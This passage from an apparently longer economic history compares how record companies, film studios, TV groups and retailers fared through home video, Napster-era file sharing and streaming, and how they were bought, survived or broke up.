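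Rental shops were a bigger obstacle for the studios than home taping. Under the first sale doctrine, a rule of American copyright law, anyone who buys a lawful copy may resell it or rent it out without paying the copyright owner again. A studio received about $63 for a tape with a list price of $99.95, and the shop paid the wholesaler about $70. If the shop rented the tape out 45 times at $3, it took in $135, and the studio got none of it.

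The studios tried several ways to get around the rule. Disney offered shops a 13-week rental license, and Columbia proposed red cassettes for rental and black ones for sale. Warner tried to license its tapes instead of selling them, and Paramount added a surcharge. The shops objected, and Warner gave up its plan. A bill to give the studios control of rental failed in February 1984, though record companies won that right the same year.

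In 1982, Paramount cut the price of *Star Trek II* from $79.95 to $39.95 and sold more than 100,000 copies, then a record. Families who wouldn't pay $80 for a film would buy one at a lower price. *Top Gun* sold 2.5 million tapes at $26.95 in its first week in 1987, and *E.T.* sold over 15 million the following year. Studios could now sell some films cheaply to families and others at a high price to rental shops. Rental income helped the studios indirectly because it let shops afford $70 tapes.

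Americans' spending on video passed the US box office in 1986. The Entertainment Merchants Association's *A History of Home Video and Video Game Retailing* puts video spending at $4.38 billion, with $3.37 billion from rentals and $1.01 billion from sales, against $3.78 billion in cinemas. Shops kept much of the video money, so studio revenue is the better test. *The Brave New Ancillary World* reports that studios' home video revenue rose from $280 million in 1980, or 7% of their total revenue, to $5.1 billion in 1990, or 38.6%. Video supplied just over half of the growth in studio revenue during the decade. Studios' income from American cinemas also rose, from about $1.2 billion to $2.1 billion, while the networks' payments for films fell from $430 million to $100 million.

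### The studios' owners and MGM's lost library

The video boom made studios attractive to buyers. Flanigan (1994), in *How Movies Grew Up to Become Videos*, names video as an important reason for the rise in the studios' value and cites Viacom's purchase of Paramount for more than $10 billion. Coca-Cola bought Columbia in 1982, Sony bought it in 1989, and Rupert Murdoch gained control of Fox in 1985. The Time merger included Warner's studio as well as its record company, and Matsushita acquired Universal when it bought MCA. All five studios count as absorbed. Disney fought off a takeover attempt in 1984 and is the only independent survivor.

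Two of the buyers, Sony and Matsushita, made the recorders that had frightened the studios, and they wanted films and music to sell alongside their machines. Matsushita, the main force behind the VHS format that defeated Sony's Betamax, bought Universal, which had fought Sony in court for eight years.

MGM, by contrast, counts as displaced, and so does United Artists, which it bought in 1981 and absorbed. MGM was in financial trouble by the middle of the decade. In 1986 the cable television owner Ted Turner bought the combined company from the investor Kirk Kerkorian for about $1.5 billion. Turner could not keep up with the debt, and within months he had sold most of the business, much of it back to Kerkorian. He kept MGM's library, including *Gone with the Wind* and *The Wizard of Oz*, and built the cable channels TNT and Turner Classic Movies on it. MGM therefore lost its old films in the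 same year that video spending overtook the box office. The studio changed hands again in 1990 and by 1995 belonged to Crédit Lyonnais, a French bank that had financed the previous buyer.

### Law, catalogue and speed

| Industry | Independent survivor | Absorbed | Displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record majors | EMI, PolyGram | CBS, MCA, RCA, Warner | None |
| Indian records | None | Gramophone Company of India | None |
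| Hollywood studios | Disney | Columbia, Fox, Paramount, Universal, Warner | MGM, United Artists |
| Total | 3 | 10 | 2 |

The 15 outcomes amount to fewer than 15 separate pieces of evidence, because the businesses belonged to only 12 groups in 1980. MCA and Warner each appear twice because, in each case, a single deal transferred both a record company and a studio. The Gramophone Company began the period as part of EMI.

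The law, the catalogue or the speed of the response could account for the differences. The law on private copying mattered less than the industries had feared. The studios lost both the Betamax case and the fight over rental, yet their revenue more than tripled. The record majors won control of rental but had to accept home taping, and they prospered too.

Enforcement against commercial pirates is a better candidate. The FBI seized 16,635 illegal videotapes in 1980 and 659,615 in 1989. It never eliminated piracy, but it kept illegal tapes from becoming the normal way to buy a film, whereas in India they were the normal way to buy a song. Comparing films in both countries helps separate the effect of the country from that of the product. According to *Piracy and New Product Creation*, the damage from unpaid copying that Valenti predicted did not occur in the United States but apparently did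 in the Indian film industry, where revenues suffered from the mid-1980s. But India was also much poorer than the United States, and poverty makes a half-price copy more tempting however strict the police are.

The evidence that catalogues help incumbents survive is mixed. The Gramophone Company's old songs did not protect its market share, but they gave it something to sell after its new owners reorganized it. MGM declined after selling its library, but it sold because it was already weak, so the sale may have been more a symptom than a cause. United Artists' James Bond films stayed with the merged company but did not keep it among the leaders.

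The effect of speed is hard to separate from the effect of law. American studios could release films on tape whenever they liked, and Paramount could halve a price without permission. The Gramophone Company needed a license to make more cassettes, and a low price would have helped it little while it couldn't make enough. The 1988 survey also found that Americans kept most of their music tapes but made most of their video recordings for temporary use. A household that tapes an album may never buy it, but one that tapes a film to watch on Saturday may still pay to own a favorite.

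EMI is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because it sold the same product on the same format in London and Calcutta in the same years. The British company was still one of the world's largest record companies in 1995, but in India EMI had given up control of a near-monopoly within about seven years of the first import reforms. The format and the product can't explain that difference, but the comparison doesn't separate the effects of import rules, licensing, piracy and local managers.

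## File sharing and the record companies after 1999

People who taped albums at home had to know someone who owned the album, and each copy sounded a little worse than its source. Napster, a free program that Shawn Fanning released in June 1999, removed both limits. It let anyone with an internet connection search strangers' music collections and copy songs from them. The songs were MP3s, compressed recordings small enough to send over a telephone line, and each copy was identical to the file it came from.

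Until 1999, record companies controlled distribution, so they could set the release date and wholesale price. They could also put one popular song on an album with eleven others and sell it for about $15. This worked only while buyers had no other way to get the song. After 1999, one person with the disc could copy its songs to a computer and share them with anyone on a file-sharing network.

### Why closing the services did not bring back the sales

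The record companies could sue Napster because its servers kept an index of which users had which songs, even though the songs stayed on users' computers and passed directly between them. They sued in December 1999, and Napster relied on the Betamax ruling, which had protected Sony when its customers copied television programs. In February 2001 a federal appeals court rejected that defense for a service that knew of particular infringing files and could block them. Napster shut down that July.

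Napster's successors, such as KaZaA, had no central index for a court to close, because users' computers passed search requests to one another. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf (2007), in *The Effect of File Sharing on Record Sales*, put KaZaA's network at 3.5 million simultaneous users by December 2002 and the major networks together at about 10 million in 2006. In June 2005, the Supreme Court ruled that a firm that promotes its software as a tool for infringement is liable for its users' infringement. Grokster, a defendant in the case, closed that November. Another program, LimeWire, lasted until a court order in October 2010.

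The RIAA, the American record companies' trade association, also sued about 35,000 individuals between September 2003 and late 2008. An average of about 5 million Americans were on file-sharing networks at any one moment between 2002 and 2006, so the suits reached fewer than one user in 140. They may have briefly helped sales. Liebowitz's *How much of the decline in sound recording sales is due to file-sharing?* (2014) shows American unit sales 28% below their 1999 level in 2003, 25% below in 2004 (the first full year of the suits), and 31% below by 2006.

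Winning in court did not bring back the old album sales either. Napster users could switch to KaZaA for free. The major labels' first download services were clumsy and restrictive, and few people used them. Apple's iTunes store, which opened in April 2003, was much better, but a customer who wanted one song now paid 99 cents for it instead of $15 for the album.

### The fall in revenue

IFPI's *Global Music Report* (2026), from the industry's international federation, puts worldwide revenue from recorded music at $22.3 billion in 1999 and $13.1 billion in 2014, a fall of 41%. Physical sales, mostly CDs, fell from $22.3 billion to $5.3 billion. Downloads, early streaming and fees for public performance replaced part of the lost revenue. Revenue began to grow again in 2015 as paid streaming spread.

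Older accounts give different figures. Nicholson's *Global Music Business Revenues Fall Below $15 Billion, According to IFPI Report* (2015) gives $26.6 billion for 1999 and $14.97 billion for 2014. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Global recorded music industry*, IFPI converts every past year into dollars at the latest exchange rates, so the whole series changes with each edition. The older figures show a similar fall, of 44%.

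Neither series is adjusted for inflation. Liebowitz's figures are, and they exclude performance fees and income from music in films and advertising. By that measure, revenue had fallen by 70% in the United States and 62% elsewhere by 2013. IFPI's series includes only physical sales for 1999 and 2000, when companies already collected some performance fees, so its starting point is probably a little low.

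Only $3.6 billion of the $9.2 billion fall in IFPI's series had happened by 2005, and most of the research on what caused the fall uses data from before then.

### How much of the fall did file sharing cause?

Popular albums are both bought and copied more, so comparing albums can't show whether file sharing reduced sales. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf needed something that changed how much Americans downloaded but not how much they wanted the music, so they used German school holidays. Germans supplied about one in six of the files that Americans downloaded. German teenagers on holiday could stay up late and share music during the American evening, which made more files available and downloads faster. The German states stagger their holidays to spread out tourist traffic, a reason unrelated to American record sales.

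The two economists obtained the logs of two file-sharing servers for 17 weeks in late 2002, covering 1.75 million downloads, and matched them with weekly American sales of 680 albums. If downloads displaced purchases, albums should have sold worse in the weeks when German holidays made them easier to copy. The estimated effect of downloads on sales was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Allowing for the margin of error, file sharing reduced sales by at most 24.1 million albums in 2002, or 3%.

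They blamed changes other than file sharing. Buyers had finished replacing their vinyl with CDs, and spending on DVDs and videotapes rose by more than $5 billion between 1999 and 2003, about twice the fall in album sales. Households without a computer also cut their spending on CDs by 43% between 1999 and 2004, though the households still without one in 2004 were a smaller and probably poorer group. They also argued that sales slumps were common, since real revenue had dropped 35% when disco collapsed between 1978 and 1983. That comparison was reasonable in 2005, when the fall since 1999 was 28% by their measure, but it no longer is.

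One of their supporting tests could easily miss a large effect of file sharing on sales. The number of American file sharers drops by about 12% in summer, when students leave their fast campus connections, yet the share of albums sold in summer barely changed after Napster, from 37.0% to 37.2%. If file sharing had cut sales by a fifth, a 12% drop in sharing would have raised the summer share only to about 37.7%, which is within the 36.4% to 37.8% range of the four years before Napster.

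Liebowitz disputed Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf's main result in *The Oberholzer-Gee/Strumpf File-Sharing Instrument Fails the Laugh Test*, objecting that their estimates imply American file sharing would stop if all German pupils were in school. The published numbers support his objection. Each extra million children on holiday went with 0.67 more downloads per album per week. The average week had 9.9 million children on holiday, which implies 6.6 holiday-related downloads per album, more than the average total of 4.4. The holiday average is also oddly high, since the maximum was 12.5 million and most of the 17 weeks fell in term time. Liebowitz's *Why the Oberholzer-Gee/Strumpf Article on File Sharing Is Not Credible* adds that the holidays increased the supply of files by less than 0.2% and that Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf never released their download data.

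Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf (2016), in *The effect of file sharing on record sales, revisited*, reply that a few heavily copied albums drive the holiday effect, since the median album had no downloads in a given week. They also say that Liebowitz's estimate of the supply of files relies on a survey that did not measure file sharing, and that their results hold when they compare albums within the same week. These points are fair, but they don't explain the average number of children on holiday.

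The method is also limited, even if the holidays work as intended, because it detects only people who skip an album because it was easy to copy that week. It misses a student who gave up buying CDs in 2000, since she buys none in any week. The paper tests for such dropouts by adjusting for the growth in file sharing during the 17 weeks, but this does not capture people who had stopped buying before then.

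Most other studies compare cities, countries or people with more and less internet access, and most find a large effect. They seem to disagree partly because some report how much file sharing reduced sales, while others report its share of the decline. If file sharing reduced American unit sales by 20% between 1999 and 2002, when they fell by 22.5% overall, it would account for nearly nine-tenths of the decline. A reader who mistook the 20% for a share of the decline would conclude that other causes explained most of it.

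Liebowitz took 12 studies that found harm and converted their results to a common measure, the share of the decline due to file sharing. File sharing accounted for all of the decline in seven studies, and for either all or about a third in an eighth, depending on the method. In the other four, its share ranged from 20% to 75%. By the same measure, Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf's upper limit is roughly a tenth of the decline since 1999.

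Zentner, Hong and Liebowitz himself wrote seven of the 12 studies, so the studies are not fully independent. The list leaves out studies that found no harm, and the conversion ignores margins of error. Liebowitz also concedes that internet access is an imperfect stand-in for file sharing, because people online may buy less music for other reasons. Copyright Evidence's *Liebowitz (2008)*, a summary of an earlier study of his, reports that internet use reduced television viewing and radio listening by only 7% to 13%, which suggests that this bias is modest.

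Even with those discounts, the evidence indicates that file sharing probably caused most of the decline up to about 2005. By 2016 Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf themselves wrote that piracy had contributed to the fall, although they still denied that it was the main cause. There is much less evidence for later years. The two studies in Liebowitz's list with data beyond 2005 attribute 65% and 75% of the decline to file sharing, but the sale of single songs and the 2008 recession complicate both estimates.

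### The five majors

Five companies sold 83.6% of the CDs bought in the United States in 2002. The same five had led the industry when Napster appeared in 1999, so their 15-year period ends in 2014.

Universal was the largest record company. Its owner, the Canadian drinks company Seagram, agreed in June 2000 to be bought by the French group Vivendi, which still owned Universal in 2014. Universal therefore counts as absorbed, but file sharing had little to do with the sale, which came when Napster was a year old and the CD business was close to its peak.

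Sony kept its record company throughout and is the only independent survivor. In 2004 it merged the business with BMG, Bertelsmann's record company, and each parent owned half of the new company. The merger went badly at first. According to Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf, losses at Sony BMG accounted for the entire fall in American album sales in 2005. Sony bought out Bertelsmann in 2008, so BMG counts as absorbed.

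Time Warner sold Warner Music in 2004 for about $2.6 billion to investors led by Edgar Bronfman Jr., who had run Seagram when it sold Universal. They took it public a year later at $17 a share. In 2011 Len Blavatnik's holding company, Access Industries, bought it for $8.25 a share, or $3.3 billion including debt. Warner was still the third-largest major in 2014 and counts as absorbed.

### EMI's debt

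EMI had survived the home-taping era as an independent company. It was smaller than its rivals and weak in the United States, and planned mergers with Warner in 2000 and BMG in 2001 failed after European regulators objected. EMI issued profit warnings in early 2007. That August the private-equity firm Terra Firma bought it for about £4.2 billion, including its existing debts. Citigroup lent more than £2.5 billion towards the price.

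The deal closed just as the credit markets seized up, so Citigroup could not sell the loan to other investors as planned. Music sales also kept falling, with worldwide physical sales dropping from $13.0 billion in 2007 to $7.4 billion in 2011, according to IFPI.

Terra Firma cut costs sharply, and EMI's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation roughly doubled, from £164 million in the year to March 2008 to £334 million two years later. But EMI's debt grew faster than the company could repay it, and by early 2011 it owed £3.4 billion, about ten times those earnings. Warner, selling into the same shrinking market, owed five to six times its own earnings. Citigroup took control of EMI on 1 February 2011 and cut the debt to £1.2 billion, and Terra Firma lost its whole investment.

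EMI would probably have lost its independence eventually from falling sales alone, since it had been looking for a partner since 2000. Its debt determined when that happened and who got the money. In November 2011 Citigroup agreed to sell the record labels to Universal for £1.2 billion and the music publishing business to a group led by Sony for $2.2 billion. European regulators made Universal sell part of what it had bought, including the Parlophone label, which went to Warner in 2013. EMI counts as displaced because its rivals divided it up.

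### The record shops

The shops that sold the majors' discs did far worse. In 1999 the leading American music chains were Musicland, Trans World, Wherehouse and Tower. Tower grew from a Sacramento drugstore into an international business with sales of about $1 billion a year. It borrowed $110 million in 1998 to expand, and its lenders took most of the shares in a 2004 bankruptcy. It filed for bankruptcy again in August 2006, and liquidators closed its American stores by the end of the year. The Japanese stores, which Tower sold in 2002 to raise cash, are still open.

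Record shops lost sales to discount chains as well as to file sharing. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf report that more than 14% of music sales moved from record stores to discounters such as Wal-Mart between 1999 and 2003. A label earned about the same whichever shop sold its CD. When a customer bought a 99-cent song from iTunes, Apple passed about 70 cents to the label or distributor. Record shops got nothing from these sales. Tower Records, for example, owned no recordings to license to Apple.

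Wherehouse went bankrupt in 2003 and Musicland in 2006. Trans World bought some of their stores, but its own chain shrank from nearly a thousand stores to about three hundred by 2014. It counts as an independent survivor because it was still the leading American music chain and its founder was still chairman and largest shareholder, though few investors would have wanted its shares.

| Company in 1999 | Position in 2014 | Outcome |
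|---|---|---|
| Universal | Largest major, owned by Vivendi | Absorbed |
| Sony | Second-largest major, same owner | Independent survivor |
| Warner | Third-largest major, owned by Access Industries | Absorbed |
| BMG | Part of Sony's record company | Absorbed |
| EMI | Divided among its rivals | Displaced |
| Musicland | Bankrupt, most stores closed | Displaced |
| Trans World | Leading music chain, much smaller | Independent survivor |
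| Wherehouse | Bankrupt, most stores closed | Displaced |
| Tower | American stores closed | Displaced |

### New music after Napster

The record companies had warned that unpaid copying would leave less money for new artists, and that less good music would be made as a result. Waldfogel (2012) tested this in *Copyright Protection, Technological Change, and the Quality of New Products* by estimating the quality of the music released each year. One index used critics' retrospective lists, such as the best albums of a decade, and two others used sales and airplay. Songs lose their audience at a fairly regular rate as they age, so if the songs of 2003 kept selling better than their age predicted, 2003 was a good year for music.

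Waldfogel found no fall in the quality of new music after Napster, and the indices based on sales and airplay suggested a rise. Revenue had dropped, but so had the cost of recording, distributing and promoting a song. A band could make an album on a home computer and find listeners online without a major label's money.

AcaWiki's *Bye, Bye, Miss American Pie*, a summary of a companion paper, points out that there is no world without file sharing to compare ours with. New music might have improved even more if people had kept paying for it. Still, the indices show that good records kept appearing while EMI was running out of money and Tower was closing its stores.

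## Streaming in music, film and television

Cassettes and MP3s left people with copies to keep, while a streaming service keeps the copies on its own computers and charges for access. Spotify, a Swedish company, launched its music service in October 2008. A subscriber could play almost any song for about the price of one album a month, but lost access on cancelling. Netflix, an American company that rented out DVDs by mail, had begun streaming films in January 2007.

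Streaming solved the record companies' piracy problem, which winning in court had not. A label that sold a song still competed with a free file of the same song, but many people would pay for a service that had nearly everything and always worked. In television, by contrast, about 100 million American households were already paying the companies every month through cable and satellite bills, and streaming gave those households a reason to stop.

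### How music streaming pays

Under the usual contract, a music streaming service pools the subscription and advertising money it earns in a country each month and pays about two-thirds of it to rights holders. Record labels get most of this, and songwriters and their publishers get the rest. The labels divide their part by share of plays. Suppose a service earns $100 million in a month and sets aside $55 million for recordings. If Universal's recordings account for 30% of plays, Universal gets $16.5 million.

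There is no fixed price per play. If everyone listened twice as much, each play would earn half as much and Universal would still get $16.5 million. Universal earns more when the service adds subscribers or raises its price. Under this system, a subscriber who plays only one small jazz label sends most of her money to other labels. Fake plays take money from every honest rights holder, so the industry worries about fraudsters who use bots to play their own uploads, many of which are now AI-made.

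The majors also protected themselves in case Spotify failed. Sony Music's 2011 US contract with Spotify, which The Verge published in 2015, provided for advances of up to $42.5 million over three years, which served as minimum guarantees. If the guarantee for a year is $16 million, Sony keeps the full amount even if its share of the pool comes to only $10 million, and Spotify pays another $4 million if the share comes to $20 million. Spotify's investors therefore carried most of the risk that people would not subscribe.

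The labels also took shares in Spotify. Swedish press reports in 2009 put the combined stake of the four majors and Merlin, an agency that negotiates for independent labels, at about 17%, bought for less than €10,000. Spotify went public in April 2018. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal has sold a chunk of Spotify stock for around $467M* (2026), Sony sold half of its 5.7% stake in 2018 for $768 million, and Warner sold its entire stake for $504 million. Universal held on until 2026, when it decided to sell half of its 3.1% stake. By the end of June it had sold just under a third of that half for $467 million. Sony would have received roughly three times as much for its half if it had waited as long.

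Universal has promised to share the proceeds with its artists, including those who have not yet earned back their advances. Taylor Swift made that a condition of signing with the company in 2018. Music Business Worldwide estimates the artists' share of the $467 million at about $131 million. Warner credited 25% of its proceeds to artists' accounts, but applied the money to any advances they still owed.

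The shares added to the industry's recovery but did not cause it. The three majors have raised about $1.7 billion from them so far, less than half of Universal's revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

### The recovery, adjusted for inflation

Recorded music brought in $31.7 billion worldwide in 2025, its eleventh straight year of growth since the low of $13.1 billion in 2014 (IFPI, 2026). Music Business Worldwide's *10 quick (and crucial) takeaways from IFPI's Global Music Report 2026* (2026) puts streaming at 69.6% of the 2025 total and paid subscriptions alone at 52.4%. Many more people now pay something every month, but the amount per person is small. Subscriptions brought in about $16.6 billion from 837 million users of paid accounts, or roughly $20 a year per user.

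The industry's nominal revenue passed its 1999 level of $22.3 billion some years ago. American consumer prices have risen by about 93% since 1999, so that figure is worth about $43 billion in 2025 dollars. After inflation, revenue is still 26% below its peak, although it has grown by nearly 80% since 2014. If revenue keeps growing at 2025's rate of 6.4% and inflation runs at 3%, it will pass the old peak in real terms in about 2034.

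Adjusting worldwide revenue for American inflation probably overstates the gap, because prices have risen much more slowly in Japan, the second-largest market. But revenue would have passed the peak in real terms only if prices across all markets had risen by less than 42%, which is unlikely. The 2025 figure also includes $2.9 billion in fees for broadcasts and public performance, which the 1999 figure leaves out. Without those fees, the gap is about a third.

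Rechardt (2025), in *IFPI looks at a decade of digital transformation in the music industry*, credits the recovery to rights holders' willingness to license new services. As IFPI's chief legal officer, he has an interest in that explanation, but the timing fits it: revenue began to grow again only as paid streaming spread. Labels' costs also fell, since they no longer had to press and ship most of what they sold. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Music streaming debates 2025 roundup*, some artists still have contracts from before streaming, when manufacturing costs may have justified giving the label 80% of the income.

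### Who shares in the growth

The three major record companies had about 80% of the American market for recent releases in 2025, slightly more than in 2024. Universal had 37.5%, Sony 25.9% and Warner 16.4%. Independent labels and others had the rest.

The major labels' position on Spotify worldwide has weakened. The majors and Merlin together had 85% of Spotify streams in 2018 and 78% in 2020, according to figures on a Towson University site. By 2024 their share was in the low seventies. It rose slightly in 2025, according to Music Business Worldwide's *The Empire Strikes Back* (2026). This measure overstates the majors' own share because it includes Merlin's independents and music that the majors distribute for other labels.

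The number of artists who release their own music has grown faster than their revenue. MIDiA Research's *Global Recorded Music Revenues Reach $36.2 Billion in 2024 Amid Slower Growth* counts 8.2 million of them in 2024. Their combined revenue rose by 4.7% that year, but their number grew by more than 16%, so the average artist's revenue fell by about a tenth. One reason is that Spotify now pays nothing for a track until it has had 1,000 plays in a year, and the money goes to more popular tracks instead. MIDiA Research's *Music Market Shares* reports that self-releasing artists lost market share in 2025 as such thresholds took effect.

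MIDiA also finds that the majors dominate revenue in North America and Europe but have only a small share elsewhere. North America and Europe still account for about 69% of world revenue, but other regions are growing faster than the United States and Canada. Revenue there grew by 3.5% in 2025, compared with 17.1% in Latin America and 15.2% in both Sub-Saharan Africa and the Middle East and North Africa, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Global recorded music revenues hit $31.7B in 2025, up 6.4% YoY* (2026). If the independents keep their share of these faster-growing markets, the majors' share of world revenue will shrink even if they keep their share in North America and Europe.

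The 15-year period for the major record labels runs from Spotify's launch in October 2008 to October 2023. Sony counts as an independent survivor, Warner as absorbed, because Access Industries bought it in 2011, and EMI as displaced. Universal is harder to code because no company took it over. It counts as absorbed because its owner, Vivendi, lost control in 2021 when it gave 60% of the shares to its own shareholders, after selling 30% to outside investors.

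The sale of Warner and the breakup of EMI also fell within the 15 years after Napster, so a total across all episodes should count each only once. The codes also don't measure how well the owners did. Access paid $3.3 billion for Warner, and the stock market valued it at nearly $13 billion when it listed again in 2020. In 2026 Universal turned down a $64 billion takeover bid from the hedge fund Pershing Square. Not all investors were convinced by the recovery, however. Music Business Worldwide's *Universal is selling 50% of its Spotify stake, generating around $1.4 billion* (2026) reports that Universal's shares had dropped about 30% in a year while its business kept growing.

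### The studios license to Netflix

Netflix's DVD business, like the video shops of the 1980s, relied on the first sale doctrine to rent out discs without the studios' permission. A stream leaves the customer with no copy, so the doctrine does not apply, and Netflix needed a license for everything it streamed. Streaming therefore gave the studios the control over rental that they had failed to win from Congress in 1984.

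Film and television companies at first sold Netflix streaming rights cheaply. In 2008 the cable channel Starz, which held the television rights to Disney and Sony films, let Netflix stream its library for a reported $30 million a year. In 2010 Time Warner's chief executive, Jeff Bewkes, dismissed the threat from Netflix by comparing it to the Albanian army. By 2011 Netflix was reportedly offering Starz ten times the earlier price. Starz refused, but other companies kept selling to Netflix.

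Licensing old series to streaming services made sense for each company on its own. The series were already made, so nearly all of the fee was profit. The damage came later and spread across the industry, because a household that cancelled cable stopped paying for every company's channels. A company that refused to license would have lost the fee and still suffered most of the damage.

Netflix used the years of cheap licenses to build an audience, then began making its own shows, starting in 2013 with *House of Cards*. In August 2017 Disney said it would pull its new films from Netflix and open its own service, Disney+, which launched in November 2019. HBO Max and Peacock, NBC Universal's service, followed in 2020 and Paramount+ in 2021. Their owners also took back popular shows. NBC Universal agreed to pay $500 million to move *The Office* from Netflix to its own service for five years, giving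 up income it could have earned from Netflix.

In 2022 Disney lost about $4 billion on streaming, Peacock lost $2.5 billion and Paramount lost $1.8 billion. Every service needed its own technology, advertising and supply of new shows, and viewers could cancel in any month.

Disney has since become profitable in streaming. EconoTimes' *Disney to End Separate SVOD Operating-Income Reporting in Fiscal 2027* (2026) reports an operating profit of $824 million from Disney+ and Hulu in the quarter to early October 2026, up from $402 million a year earlier. An extra week in the accounting year contributed about $160 million of that profit. The margin for the full year was 11.5%, compared with close to 30% for Netflix in 2025. Disney will stop publishing its streaming profit, which will make its progress harder for outsiders to follow. It plans to spend $26 billion on content in 2027, according to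 Manfredi's *Disney+ and Hulu's Combined Q4 Profit Climbs to $824 Million* (2026).

Peacock stopped growing in the third quarter of 2026, when it had 48 million subscribers, the same number as in the second, according to Finn (2026) in *Peacock Maintained 48 Million Subscribers in Q3 2026, Despite Price Hike*.

### The cable bundle

A cable company paid the owner of each channel a monthly fee for every household that received it, whether or not anybody watched. Families that never watched sports still paid for ESPN, Disney's sports network. The channels also sold advertising. Together, the fees and advertising paid for much of what the studios' parent companies did.

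Subscriptions to the traditional pay-TV bundle peaked at 101 million households in 2012 and have since fallen by more than half, according to S&P Global's *Has streaming hurt or helped TV revenue?* (2025). These figures leave out bundles of live channels sold over the internet, such as YouTube TV. A survey that includes them, reported in TV Technology's *U.S. Households With Live Pay-TV Service Subscriptions Declines To 66%*, found that 66% of households with a television have live pay TV, down from 88% a decade earlier.

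Losing a cable household means losing far more revenue than one streaming subscription brings in. S&P Global puts the average monthly bill at $122 for the traditional bundle and $10 for a streaming service, so a household that cancelled cable would need about twelve streaming subscriptions to spend the same amount. Yet Americans as a whole still pay for video. They hold more than half a billion subscriptions, and S&P Global expected total revenue to reach a record in 2025. The money now goes to different companies, and a good part of it goes to Netflix and YouTube.

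The decline in pay-TV subscriptions has slowed. Subscriptions rose by 303,000 in the third quarter of 2025, their first increase since 2017, according to TV Technology's *Analyst*. But MediaPost's *Trad Pay TV Declines Again* (2026) reports a 4.1% drop in the second quarter of 2026, though earlier drops were as large as almost 7%. Some cable companies now include streaming apps in the bundle, which gives customers less reason to leave. Charter, one of the largest, lost 21,000 video customers that quarter, compared with 80,000 a year earlier, according to Digiday (2026).

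ESPN shows how a strong channel can make up for lost households, at least for a time. It reached 54 million households in the fall of 2026, down from 61 million a year earlier and nearly 100 million in 2011 (Keys, 2026, *Cord-cutting continues to erode ESPN's subscriber base*). Even so, Disney's sports division increased its revenue by 16% in the latest quarter, its subscription and channel fees by 18%, and its operating profit by 53% to nearly $1.4 billion. ESPN has also sold its channels directly to viewers since August 2025, and it acquired the NFL Network in exchange for a 10% stake in itself. It may not be able to raise its fees forever. An S&P analyst quoted by Fortune (2025) doubts that live sports still keep people from canceling cable.

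### Seven groups and a video chain

When Netflix began to stream, seven companies led American film and television, and Blockbuster led video rental. The 15-year period for these companies ran from January 2007 to January 2022. Two deals closed soon afterwards or affected the outcome later, so the table also gives each company's position in December 2026.

| Company in 2007 | What happened by January 2022 | Outcome | December 2026 |
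|---|---|---|---|
| Disney | Still independent, bought most of Fox in 2019 | Independent survivor | Independent |
| Time Warner | AT&T bought it in 2018 | Absorbed | Part of Skydance |
| News Corporation (Fox) | Split in 2013, sold its studio and most entertainment channels in 2019 | Displaced | Studio belongs to Disney, Fox News and the Fox network to the Murdochs' Fox Corporation |
| NBC Universal | Comcast bought control in 2011 | Absorbed | Comcast is moving to spin it off |
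| Viacom | Merged into CBS in 2019 | Absorbed | Part of Skydance |
| CBS | Took in Viacom, same controlling family | Independent survivor | Part of Skydance |
| Sony Pictures | Same owner | Independent survivor | Same owner |
| Blockbuster | Bankrupt in 2010 | Displaced | Company-run stores closed |

Three of the classifications depend on judgment. The Redstone family controlled both Viacom and CBS throughout, so a looser rule would count both as independent survivors, and a stricter one would count CBS as absorbed too. News Corporation counts as displaced because its owners broke it up, although the Murdoch family sold at a very high price and still runs a large television company. Depending on these choices, two to five of the eight companies were independent survivors.

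Ownership has changed a great deal since the period ended. In April 2022 AT&T gave up Time Warner's business, which merged with the cable group Discovery to form Warner Bros. Discovery. In August 2025 David Ellison's production company, Skydance, took over Paramount, formerly Viacom and CBS. Netflix then competed to buy Warner's studio and streaming business but dropped out when the price rose. Paramount Skydance completed its purchase of all of Warner Bros. Discovery on October 6, 2026 (Fischer, 2026, *Paramount closes historic $110B deal for Warner Bros. Discovery to create Skydance*), and renamed itself Skydance.

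Three of the seven groups of 2007 are therefore now one company. It owns Paramount, Warner Bros., CBS, CNN and HBO Max, and it plans to merge HBO Max with Paramount+. The $110 billion price includes Warner's debts. ABC News' *Paramount completes its takeover of Warner Bros to become one Hollywood giant* (2026) gives $81 billion for the shares alone. Skydance has $87.5 billion of debt, some of it at nearly 9% interest. EMI's history suggests that debt on that scale could determine who owns the company next, regardless of how its films perform.

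Comcast, by contrast, spun off most of its cable channels as a company called Versant at the start of 2026. *Comcast Pulls the Trigger on NBCU Spinoff* (Cynopsis, 2026) reports that in July Comcast moved to spin off NBCUniversal as well.

Blockbuster had about 8,000 shops worldwide in 2007. From late 2006 it competed with Netflix by letting customers who rented by mail exchange their discs in its shops, and Netflix lost subscribers for a while in the spring of 2007. But Blockbuster was heavily in debt. It had borrowed to pay its shareholders about $900 million when Viacom separated from it in 2004. The mail service lost money, the board was fighting with the investor Carl Icahn, and a new chief executive cut back the service in 2007. Blockbuster went bankrupt in September 2010, and the satellite company Dish bought what was left the next year. Most Netflix customers were still renting discs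 while Blockbuster was failing, so streaming hastened its collapse but did not cause its trouble. Like Tower Records, Blockbuster owned shops but no rights, so it had nothing to license to the services that replaced it.

### Why rights were enough in music

Record companies and studios both owned what people wanted to hear or watch, but record companies had more power to withhold it from streaming services. People expect a music service to have everything. Without Universal, Spotify would have lacked a large share of the songs its users played every day, and losing any one of the major labels would have made the service seem broken. A single star had much less power. Spotify kept growing while Taylor Swift withheld her albums from late 2014 until June 2017.

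A missing studio matters less to a video service than a missing record label does to a music service, because viewers need only something good to watch. Netflix grew from about 167 million subscribers at the end of 2019, just after Disney+ opened, to about 231 million three years later, although Disney and others had taken films and shows away. It could also commission replacements, because people watch most series once and then want a new one. Songs are harder to replace. Spotify could not have commissioned a substitute for the Beatles, because people play their favorites for decades. Recordings more than 18 months old account for roughly three-quarters of American listening.

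The contracts differed too. A label's income rises with the service's revenue, while a studio usually licensed its films for a fixed fee over several years. When Netflix doubled its subscribers, the studio earned nothing more until the contract ran out, and by then Netflix needed the studio less.

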